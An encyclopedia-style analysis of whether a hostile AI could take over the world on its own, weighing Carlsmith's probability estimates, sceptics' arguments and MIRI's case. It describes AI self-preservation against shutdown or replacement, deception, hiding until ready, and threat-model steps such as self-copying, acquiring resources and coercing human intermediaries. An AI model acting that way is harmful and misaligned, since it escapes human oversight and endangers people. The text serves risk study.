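# Could a Hostile AI Take Over the World on Its Own?

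## What the question means

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or several acting together, gains lasting control over humanity's future against people's will. Philosophers, computer scientists and a growing number of policymakers treat it as a risk worth studying. Much of their argument concerns why a machine built to be useful might end up with goals opposed to people's. Whether such a machine, if one existed, could seize control with no malicious person behind it is a separate question. Sceptics expect it would fail, because it would depend on people for electricity, hardware and physical work, and because plans on that scale go wrong once their victims start to organise. Others reply that a capable enough system, or enough copies of a weaker one, could pay, deceive, threaten or persuade people into supplying whatever it lacked.

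### Bad actors and hostile AIs

A hostile AI is an AI system that pursues goals opposed to human interests without anyone directing it to. A bad actor is a person, group or state that deliberately uses AI to do harm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, classify the two separately, as "rogue AIs" and "malicious use". The remedies also differ. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a would-be dictator needs an aligned AI, meaning roughly one that tries to do what its designers or users want, because a system that ignores his orders is useless to him. The danger from a hostile AI arises where alignment has failed, so some techniques that make AI more obedient may reduce the risk from hostile AI but increase the risk from bad actors.

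News of criminals who profit from AI is weak evidence about what a hostile AI could do on its own, because a criminal has resources that the AI would start without. He has a body, so he can carry a parcel or unlock a door. He has a legal identity, so he can have a bank account and sign a lease. He usually has allies, and a state that misuses AI also has territory and an army. To hold money or rent a building, a hostile AI has to use a real person's identity, forge one, or find somebody to act for it.

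It may instead have copies, speed and access to networks. A copy is one running instance of a model, and many can run at once. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that artificial systems are much easier to duplicate than brains, and that copies might share information and coordinate better than groups of people do. Processors cycle at about 2 gigahertz, while neurons fire at a few hundred hertz at most. That is a ratio of roughly ten million to one, but it compares components and doesn't measure how fast an AI thinks. An AI agent, which uses tools to take actions over many steps rather than only answering questions, gets network access as part of its work.

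These assets are limited because every copy needs a computer that somebody owns and pays for. Lacking territory is less of a handicap than it looks. Carlsmith observes that an AI in a military conflict may have no "return address" where its opponents could threaten to strike back. People have a compensating advantage because they built the world's infrastructure for their own use.

The two kinds of danger can mix. A hostile AI may hire criminals or ally with a state. Anyone who carries out a step of its plan, knowingly or not, is a human intermediary, whether an extortionist or a courier who doesn't know who sent the parcel. A bad actor may also release an AI and let it act on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues list people who might do so on purpose, from workers ruined by automation to ideologues who regard AI as humanity's rightful successor. They also describe an early case from 2023. One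 month after the release of the model GPT-4, an open-source project turned it into an agent, ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity" and "establish global dominance". ChaosGPT compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets meant to influence people, but it could not plan far ahead, hack computers or spread. Because a person chose its goals, the case began as misuse. But once nobody steers a released agent, its chances of taking over the world are about the same as those of a hostile AI with the same abilities.

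### What would count as a takeover

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two senses of power. One party has "power over" another to the extent that it can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, somebody loses by definition, but a party can gain "power to" without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can her patients. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, computing and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to seek "power to", and an AI could in principle gain a great deal of it without leaving people worse off.

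Bales identifies two further steps that could lead from a powerful AI to powerless people. The AI might seek power over people in order to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. Or it might take so many resources that too little remains for everyone else. The first route is most plausible for an AI of middling strength, because a weak system could not subdue anyone and a vastly superior one would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human anger. Bales calls this middle range the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. Even within it, an AI may do better by trading with people than by using force, since people could retaliate and enlist other AI systems to help them. The second route does not require middling strength and depends instead on how far the AI's goals extend. An AI whose goal had no limit in time or scale could use any quantity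 of resources, while one with a modest goal would take only what it needed.

Bales considers the arguments for the strongest of these assumptions speculative. If we suppose that a hostile AI attempts a takeover, we grant several of these assumptions at once. The Goldilocks zone still matters, because it bears on how long an AI seeking to take over would still need people.

Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and takeover comes closest to this last one. A population could be well fed and employed but still disenfranchised. An AI that blackmailed a thousand people into obedience for a week would have dominated them without taking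 over the world. Takeover also need not be violent. Carlsmith allows that an AI's main route to power could be peaceful, for example through selling goods and services that people value.

Extinction, the death of every human being, is a narrower outcome than takeover and harder to bring about, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have examined it separately. Bales argues that a takeover by an AI indifferent to people would remove one safeguard against extinction, which is that people who care whether humanity survives now make many of the big decisions. But billions could live on under a takeover, so showing that extinction is nearly impossible would not show that takeover is unlikely.

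Takeover also differs from a disaster that people recover from, however large. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade what policymakers call "loss of control" by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). Their mildest grade, deviation, covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, with losses below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

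Stix and colleagues built this scale because official definitions of loss of control differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the researchers' reading, this could already cover a coding system that wiped a company's database against explicit instructions. The International AI Safety Report defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", which is much closer to a takeover. The scale leaves out takeovers that people survive. The researchers considered human disempowerment too uncertain to plot, so the scenarios in the strict category are all extinctions.

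### The probability at issue

The chance of a takeover is the product of three others:

P(takeover) = P(hostile) × P(attempt, given hostile) × P(success, given attempt)

The question is only about the third factor. Someone who puts the first near zero can still ask it, just as an engineer can ask whether a dam would survive an earthquake without predicting one.

The third factor is hard to interpret because it depends on which AIs make attempts and when. Carlsmith remarks that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make bids for power that will probably fail. The actual attempts might then be a mixture of blunders by weak systems and well-prepared moves by strong ones, and an average over such a mixture would mean little. A more useful quantity is the chance that a system of stated ability would succeed if it tried under stated conditions. Attempts can also repeat. If each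 had a 1% chance of success and all were independent, a hundred of them would give a 63% chance of at least one success. They are unlikely to be independent, since a failed attempt puts people on their guard, but a low chance of success for each attempt does not show that all of them would fail.

Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy, hacking and persuasion. These systems also make plans using a model of the world that includes what gaining power over people would achieve.

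| | Premise | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, yet look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, over $1 trillion in all | 65% |
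| 5 | This power-seeking scales up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product of the six figures, all from April 2021, is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the six figures unchanged, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from the fifth premise. He warns against relying on any of these figures. When he tried low and high inputs, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

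Only the fifth premise concerns success, and Carlsmith gives it a 40% probability, with reasons to go lower and higher. On the lower side, a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of disempowering nearly everyone, and he insists that going from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial". Frightening failures might also prompt recalls, new laws or bans. On the higher side, if the first four premises had come true, the world would already have handled its warnings badly.

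His 40% is presumably higher than the P(success, given attempt) that his 2021 view implied for a single attempt, for two reasons. It assumes that power-seeking systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, which excludes every attempt that people stop before that point. It also covers everything such systems do up to 2070.

Other people have estimated probabilities for the same premises, and they disagree widely on the fifth. Open Philanthropy consulted twelve outside reviewers, eleven of whom gave this premise a separate probability. Their estimates ranged from under 1% to 95%, with a median of 50%. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, estimated 5% in May 2023. If Carlsmith's other five figures stay the same, 5% on this premise lowers his total to about 0.6%, and 95% raises it to about 12%.

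Most surveys don't help answer this question because respondents give a single probability of catastrophe or extinction by some date. That number combines the three factors and often includes catastrophes caused by bad actors. A respondent who thinks hostile AI is unlikely but would be unstoppable can give the same answer as one who thinks it is likely but would be weak.

### Three levels of capability

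Some of the spread in these estimates may come from people picturing different machines. This section distinguishes three levels. The lowest is present agents, the systems that companies run or test as of late 2026. They are often measured by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. The next level is human-level AI in large numbers. A single system at this level can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do. One such system would not be a threat by itself, so the worry is about many copies with a common purpose. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that numbers alone could be enough for a takeover. The highest level is superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

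Published arguments fit these levels only loosely. Carlsmith's systems have to beat the best humans at some tasks but not all, which puts them somewhere between the second and third levels. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that is superior to people in virtually every cognitive capacity, so their AGI belongs with superintelligence. They also stipulate that it could dominate humanity. That assumption is reasonable in a paper about the trade-off between misuse and misalignment, but it is the point on which sceptics and worriers disagree.

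Carlsmith separates "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable" and warns against assuming that even the most capable systems would have every physically possible skill. A system could far outperform the best individuals and still fall short of the best human organisations using the best technology, including AI systems on their side. Its success would depend on its opponents' strength as well as its own ability, and by then their defences would be better in some respects than those of 2021.

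### What any takeover needs

Whatever its level, an AI trying to take over would have to do five things: keep running, gain resources, get physical work done, overcome resistance and keep what it had won. If it failed at any one of them, the attempt would end. With an 80% chance at each, it would succeed about a third of the time if the five were independent. They are not independent, since money buys both labour and computing. There may also be several ways to do each one.

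To keep running, an AI needs computers and electricity, and it must either stay hidden or be impossible for people to remove. In Carlsmith's examples, a laboratory that notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet shuts it down, but a system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of machines around the world might be very hard to eradicate. The main resources an AI would seek are money and more computing power. It could get money by stealing, investing, or selling something useful. Computing power may be harder to get, because many others want it and a chip factory costs billions of dollars.

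An AI could get physical work done through automated equipment or through people. Factories, vehicles and drones that run without human input are easier to control from a distance, so the more of the world's machinery is automated, the fewer people a plan requires. For the rest, an AI would have to secure human labour, and Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways to do so. Developing new weapons or manufacturing methods also requires physical work, because it depends on laboratories and experiments that take time however fast the AI thinks.

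Resistance would come from police forces, armies, companies and quite possibly other AI systems, including hostile ones with different goals. An AI could respond by using weapons or threatening to use them. It could also set its opponents against one another, or become so useful that few people wanted to resist.

After seizing power, an AI would also have to keep it. An AI that seized a country's power grid and lost it a month later would have caused a bounded disaster, in Stix and colleagues' terms, rather than a takeover. Chips fail and power stations need fuel and repair, so the AI would need a way to keep itself running for years while being watched by people who now know what it is. Carlsmith also considers a stalemate, in which people cannot dislodge an AI without ruinous measures, such as shutting down the internet, and end up sharing power with it. He doubts that this would be stable,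 since an AI with long-term goals would have reason to keep increasing its share of power.

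## The case that a hostile AI would fail

Sceptics doubt that an AI could turn its abilities into control of the world, because it would have to gain resources, labour and security while people worked against it. Few of them base this doubt on a low opinion of AI. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect machines to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) lists more than a dozen gaps in the argument for existential risk ("x-risk") but still calls that risk a reasonable concern.

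### Intelligence and power

In many takeover stories, an AI without a body bribes, blackmails and persuades people over the internet until enough of them do what it wants. Adam Elkus objects in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that only the humans in these stories face what the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction: wrong information, breakdowns and, above all, other people with plans of their own.

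Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which Putin planned largely alone and in secret. He needed to know which Ukrainians would fight and which would collaborate, so he depended on informants, spies and senior officers, who had reasons to tell their superiors what they wanted to hear. The plan failed even though he had a state and an army. An AI that acts only through others would depend on reports in the same way. People also deceive software. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to make the companies' software raise fares, and a good deal of online traffic consists of fake users producing fake clicks, so an AI that studied people through such data would be partly misled.

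Elkus grants that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. The Putin example is weaker than it looks, because Putin had already gained lasting control of a nuclear-armed state, and he kept it even after he misjudged Ukraine and his plan failed. Elkus also points to the American health authorities, who could not get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic despite their expertise. But the authorities needed nearly everyone to cooperate, whereas a hostile AI might need only a few well-placed helpers.

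In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, web developer Maciej Cegłowski uses examples with animals to argue that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control. He says Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, and an AI would also start without a usable body and have to get its way by talking. Albert Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but the outcome would then have depended on strength, and the cat might still have resisted successfully. Cegłowski also cites the Australian soldiers who set out to cull emus with machine guns in the 1930s. The emus scattered, and most got away.

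In the cat and emu examples, the cleverer side loses an encounter, which is different from failing to gain lasting control. People decide what most pet cats eat and whether they breed. Australia later used fences and bounties against the emus, which had no influence on where the fences went. Written bribes and threats also work on people, but not on cats.

Grace's better argument is about where human power comes from. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because he has knowledge accumulated by earlier people and institutions, such as banks, that help strangers coordinate. Within a single society, intelligence makes much less difference. By the estimates Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year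 more than people of average IQ. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So there is little reason to expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to out-invent a whole society.

Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and a hostile AI may start with none of them. Grace knows of no reason why a lead in intelligence must eventually outweigh a shortage of everything else. She adds that large corporations already fit much of the usual description of a dangerous AI, since they pursue goals, seek power and can do things no individual can. They cause real problems but have not taken over. She mentions the possible answer that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in somewhat. Copies of a hostile AI might not restrain one another.

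*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, disagrees, arguing that an agent which plans, persuades and coordinates better than people can take control of the resources and institutions that matter. It offers the British colonisation of Australia as a precedent. The British had stronger technology and organisation than the people whose land they took, but were not individually cleverer. This supports Grace's account of where power comes from, and it also shows that the side with weaker technology and organisation can lose its land.

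How much protection Grace's argument offers therefore depends on whether AIs can match a whole society, not just one person. Present agents cannot, and they work mostly with access that somebody has granted them. It is less clear whether human-level AIs could in large numbers. A hundred thousand copies would equal the Manhattan Project's workforce, at least for work done at a computer, and Grace's best guess is that AI systems would absorb written knowledge and coordinate more easily than people do. Income differences between people of varying IQ are poor evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because those people all fall within the human range. Grace treats the total amount of AI thinking as the open question. The AIs probably couldn't take over the world if all of them together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million present-day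 civilisations.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a policy on the same distinction. They separate a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and want people to limit the power they give AI systems, however capable the systems become. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. Their policy works well against an AI that can only use what people give it, but less well against one that is good at hacking, which may obtain access nobody meant it to have.

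### How far ahead anyone can plan

Barak and Edelman focus on foresight. They say an agent has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of its actions. They call a goal long-term if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world, over long periods and among many other agents. Winning a game of chess and designing a bridge to a specification are short-term goals, because somebody can judge the result on its own merits. Maximising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal, and nobody can assess a strategy for it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

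They accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. For humans to lose control, AIs with long-term goals would also have to be the only powerful ones in several key fields. Otherwise people could defend themselves with short-term systems, such as ones that write software secure enough to keep intruders out. The two authors imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the AI-run firm would have much of an advantage.

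Their reason is that the world is hard to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors in what a forecaster knows about the present grow exponentially. If the initial error is e and it doubles every d days, it reaches the largest tolerable error E after T days, where

T = d × log₂(E / e)

If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely extends the forecast by less than a week (2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 days). Another tenfold improvement adds the same again. Weather forecasting works roughly this way. Barak and Edelman expect much the same of economies and politics, though they don't claim that these meet the formal definition of chaos. Beyond some time horizon, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

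They also cite figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men, whose cognitive ability the army had tested.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
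| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in that ability, about three standard deviations above the average, and they plainly don't. But in the same data, heads of large firms score higher than heads of small ones, so ability may matter somewhat even in jobs with long time horizons. The gap between a mayor and a doctor is also a poor guide to the gap between a person and a superintelligence.

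The bigger weakness is that a takeover might not need long forecasts. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working. If it has to run exactly as written, it succeeds about 35% of the time. If the AI can retry each failed step once, the figure rises to about 90%. But failures attract attention, and if one in five exposes the whole plan, the chance of success is about 75%, still far better than 35%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an AI that can correct mistakes depends much less on foresight.

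Grace makes a related point about headroom, the room for improvement above human performance. She thinks AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people do, but contests are different because the winner only has to be better than the opponent. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay complained that a hostile AI has to find only one strategy that beats people, so the essay would need to show that none exists. That asks too much, since they claim only that the balance of evidence is on their side, but it is a fair objection to their confident title.

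Their argument also depends on the loyalty of the short-term systems that help people. They admit in a footnote that training an AI only on short-term goals might accidentally produce one with long-term goals, though they think avoiding this is easier than aligning a system built to care about the long term. If the human-led firm's AI engineers were copies of the hostile model, they would be serving the firm's competitor.

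The limits of prediction are a serious obstacle for present agents, which would have to improvise for months in a world that reacts to them. Human-level AIs could predict no further ahead than people can, but many fast copies could notice and repair failures sooner. A superintelligence could not foresee everything either, but it might not need to if it could adjust its plans faster than its opponents could.

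### Knowledge that only experiments supply

Some takeover scenarios rely on inventions that don't exist yet. In one scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, an AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the products in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds self-replicating machines that kill everyone. Nobody knows how to design such a factory, and sceptics argue that an AI could not learn how by thinking alone.

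Engineers learn a lot by building things and seeing what breaks. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Some of the knowledge is not written down. Grace notes that a factory's owner can use the intellectual work of the people who built it, even if the owner couldn't explain that work. Cegłowski thinks that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make microchips again.

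Simulation can replace only some of this work. In principle, the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics describes how the electrons in a molecule behave. To store the exact solution on a grid with ten points for each coordinate, a computer needs about 10³ᴺ numbers for N electrons, because each electron has three coordinates. A water molecule has ten electrons and needs 10³⁰ numbers. Three water molecules need 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, many of them very good, and check the results by experiment, and an AI would have to do the same.

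The time physical work takes also limits how much an AI would gain from thinking faster. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and physical work takes up the rest, even instantaneous thinking can't speed the project up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − s). For example, if a project takes six years of thinking and four years of building and testing, an infinitely fast thinker would still need four years, unless it found a way to do less building and testing.

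A superintelligence might find a way to develop a technology with fewer experiments. People who have built something before usually need fewer attempts the next time, and a better scientist can choose an experiment that rules out many hypotheses at once. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins without solving the quantum equations. This saves experiments, but AlphaFold needed experiments too, because it learned from more than a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had already worked out. A hostile AI could also choose among several possible technologies and would need only one of them to work.

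Experiments also need a physical site, deliveries and usually staff, which would make a secret project easier to notice. But an AI working in a legitimate laboratory could do much of its research openly, as part of its job.

The argument that new technology requires slow experiments is strongest against takeovers in which a human-level AI relies on exotic weapons. Such an AI could quickly do the parts of science that need no laboratory, but it would then have to wait for experimental results, as human scientists do. Present agents are even less able to run such a research programme. For a superintelligence, the need for experiments makes Yudkowsky's scenario slower and less certain without ruling it out. An AI of any ability would avoid most of this problem if it used only existing means, such as stolen money and ordinary weapons.

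### Flawed first attempts

Some sceptics expect that many hostile AIs will want to take over the world but be unable to. All complex software has bugs and all human minds have flaws, so they assume that advanced AI will have some too. Developers remove the faults that spoil a system's ordinary work but can easily miss others. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories without any harm to his chess. An AI could similarly be excellent at its job and hold equally strange beliefs about how governments would respond to an attack.

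A hostile AI also couldn't rehearse a takeover at full scale, and some steps would depend on facts it couldn't deduce. For example, however well it reasoned, it couldn't reliably guess a person's password on the first try from a log of their chats.

A hostile AI would have reason to wait until it was stronger, unless its developer was about to replace it with a newer model that had different goals. Waiting might then mean losing its only opportunity, so it might act despite poor odds. If it failed, people would learn of the danger and the method it had used, and they could spend more on safety and improve their defences before a more capable system made an attempt.

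Whether this makes people safer depends on whether the defences or the AIs improve faster. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and every failure leads people to take precautions that halve the chance of the next. Then the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is only about 2%. If AI progress between attempts cancels out the precautions by doubling the chance, each attempt has a 1% chance, and the combined chance is the 63% calculated earlier.

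*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, denies that there would be useful warnings. Its author does not expect a hostile superintelligence to reduce a company's revenue by behaving badly before its takeover succeeds. The author, who has worked on a lot of software, also has little faith in companies' ability to catch faults. They tend to notice bugs in payment and registration systems, which they monitor closely, but miss many elsewhere. So even a clumsy AI might go unnoticed if its mistakes did not affect anything the company measured.

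The claim that AI would be bad at a task nobody had trained it for is also weaker than it sounds. Nobody is likely to train a model to conquer the world, but companies have good commercial reasons to train models in cybersecurity, strategic planning, persuasion and managing large organisations. Those skills are much closer to what a takeover requires than Fischer's chess was to his politics.

The argument fits present agents well, since they make odd mistakes and developers can examine the records afterwards. Large numbers of human-level AI copies would share skills, but they would also share blind spots, and one careless copy could expose them all. A superintelligence would probably make fewer revealing mistakes, so any warning might have to come from earlier attempts by weaker systems. If the first system to make an attempt is already very strong, people will have had no practice at stopping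 one. The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger if AI progresses gradually than if its abilities jump suddenly.

### One agent against everyone else

Some sceptics think a hostile general-purpose AI would lose to specialised systems that worked for people, each better than it in one field. Similarly, a triathlon winner is rarely the best swimmer, cyclist or runner in the world, and a relay team of three specialists would beat any triathlete. To take over the world, the AI might have to be close to the best at hacking, strategy, persuasion, engineering and several other things at once.

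Among people, that combination is extremely rare. The chance that someone is in the top one in a thousand at eight different skills would be one in 10²⁴ if the skills were unrelated, and one in a thousand if they were perfectly correlated. Human abilities are somewhere in between. General-purpose AI models seem to be closer to perfect correlation, because a new generation usually improves at many tasks together, as GPT-4 did over GPT-3. A general-purpose model can also use specialised tools for skills it lacks, such as a chess program if it plays chess badly.

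Grace makes the comparison more carefully by comparing advanced AI, as Carlsmith does, with people who have AI tools of their own. An AI that makes pictures looks very fast next to an artist from 2015, but much less so next to an artist with an image generator. An AI agent has an advantage over a person with tools when events move quickly, because passing work between the person and the tool takes time, but this delay hardly matters for a large decision that takes months.

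Chess is one test of whether people remain useful in teams with AIs. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament of that kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught program, brought a jump in playing strength, and they presume that the human would now be superfluous. A commenter on Grace's essay argues more generally that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs working together will beat a person working with one. But chess is an unusually tidy contest, and it leaves out what people control in the real world, such as land, laws and the right to switch machines off.

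Specialisation makes it unlikely that a single present-day agent could beat everyone else. This argument is weaker against a hostile AI with thousands of copies, which could divide the work among themselves as people do. Copies of the same model could still be worse than the specialists in every field, but they would not need to be the best at everything if their opponents failed to combine their strengths. Whether a superintelligence could win depends more on the number and quality of the other AIs than on how it compares with unaided people. If many comparable systems were on people's side, it might not have enough of a lead to win.

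### Older claims about AI's limits

Sceptics often point to AI researchers' record of failed predictions. The philosopher Michael Huemer begins *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Computers did eventually reach that standard, but not until 1997, which is a good reason to distrust the dates in such predictions.

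Some sceptical claims are now out of date. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that the best coding models seemed to struggle with anything more advanced than basic demonstrations, but coding agents now write software that large companies use. Newport's wider point was that nobody has shown how to get from current systems to ones that build new, cutting-edge computer systems on their own, and that doesn't depend on his remark about coding models.

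Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" in 2016 because it couldn't be tested experimentally with the technology of the time. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated the line but left out his qualification about current technology. By then, researchers were running experiments on whether agents deceive people, break into computers or resist being switched off. Such experiments can't show how a superintelligence would behave, but they test some of the steps assumed in takeover stories.

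Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards for its actions, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. They expected long tasks to be especially hard to learn. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, fewer than one attempt in a hundred gets through 500 steps, so the system rarely receives a reward to learn from. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training agents, and measured time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours. This progress weakens one reason for expecting AI to stay bad at long tasks, but it doesn't refute the essay's main claim. Most of the measured tasks have results that somebody can check, which makes them short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition however many hours they take. A takeover would last much longer, and the opponents would adapt to it.

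## The case that a hostile AI could succeed

Two separate arguments support the claim that a hostile AI could take over the world. The first is that a superintelligence could outplay people as a grandmaster outplays a beginner. The second is that AIs no cleverer than skilled people could win because there are so many of them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call these arguments "supercapability" and "supernumerosity" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. They add that people might voluntarily give AI systems a good deal of power, for example by letting them control military drones. That would make either kind of takeover easier.

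### Superior ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument from ability its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "cognitive superpowers". In Holden Karnofsky's summary in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an AI with these powers could design better AI systems, break into software all over the world, manipulate people, make a fortune quickly, plan better than any human, and develop weapons that are cheap to build but strong enough to defeat armies. These abilities reinforce one another. An AI that is very good at AI research can make its successors better at the other five, and the money it makes can buy more computing power for all six. A good enough planner would also never begin an attempt that people could detect and stop.

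A "decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the whole world. Such a lead is hard to get. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the Soviet Union. American leaders had few bombs at first, and they did not want that war. A hostile AI would, by assumption, want to take over, but a lead in one technology might not be enough for it either.

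The usual explanation of how an AI could get so far ahead is that AI systems would improve AI systems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain why this might not lead to explosive progress. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 saved researchers time, including those at Xerox who were designing the next photocopier, yet photocopiers did not improve explosively. Suppose AI systems design a next generation that performs twice as well, but later generations improve performance by only 1.5 times, then 1.25 times, 1.125 times and so on. Performance levels off at a little under five times the starting point. If each generation doubles performance instead, ten generations multiply it by about a thousand.

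For the loop to keep accelerating, a doubling of research effort has to at least double the quality of the software. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at roughly even, based on past rates of improvement in several kinds of software. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

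Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most forceful current case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compare a superintelligence, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as humans and so do about two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI expects it to defeat us with better technology, as a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century. It would also have no reason to fight fairly, and could make itself indispensable or stay hidden until it was ready to strike. It could prepare several plans at once and would need only one to work.

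MIRI accepts that waiting for experiments would slow such an AI down, but replies that people already run fewer tests when each one is slow or expensive. Google's programmers try several designs in a day, whereas the designers of a space probe plan for years and simulate everything they can, because they can't fly the probe twice. A very fast thinker would plan every experiment as carefully as people plan a space probe. In the earlier example, infinitely fast thought still left four years of building and testing. If better planning also removed three quarters of that work, the project would take one year.

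Nobody knows how often planning could replace that much testing. Space probes succeed partly because earlier missions measured the conditions they would meet, and some still fail. Like the earlier ratio of processor to neuron speeds, the figure of ten thousand compares components, not whole systems. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, use an estimate that people think at around 380 words a minute. Ten thousand times that is about 63,000 words a second. Many copies working as a large workforce can produce words that fast together, but the rate is far beyond any present model's speed on a single train of thought.

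### The chess analogy

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, uses a chess comparison to answer people who ask exactly how a superintelligence would win. Anyone can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat a club player, but a person who could reliably predict his moves would play as well as he does.

Chess ratings put the idea into a formula. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

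E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula doesn't refer to particular moves. But the ratings come from many past games, and there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rating for an AI or for humanity.

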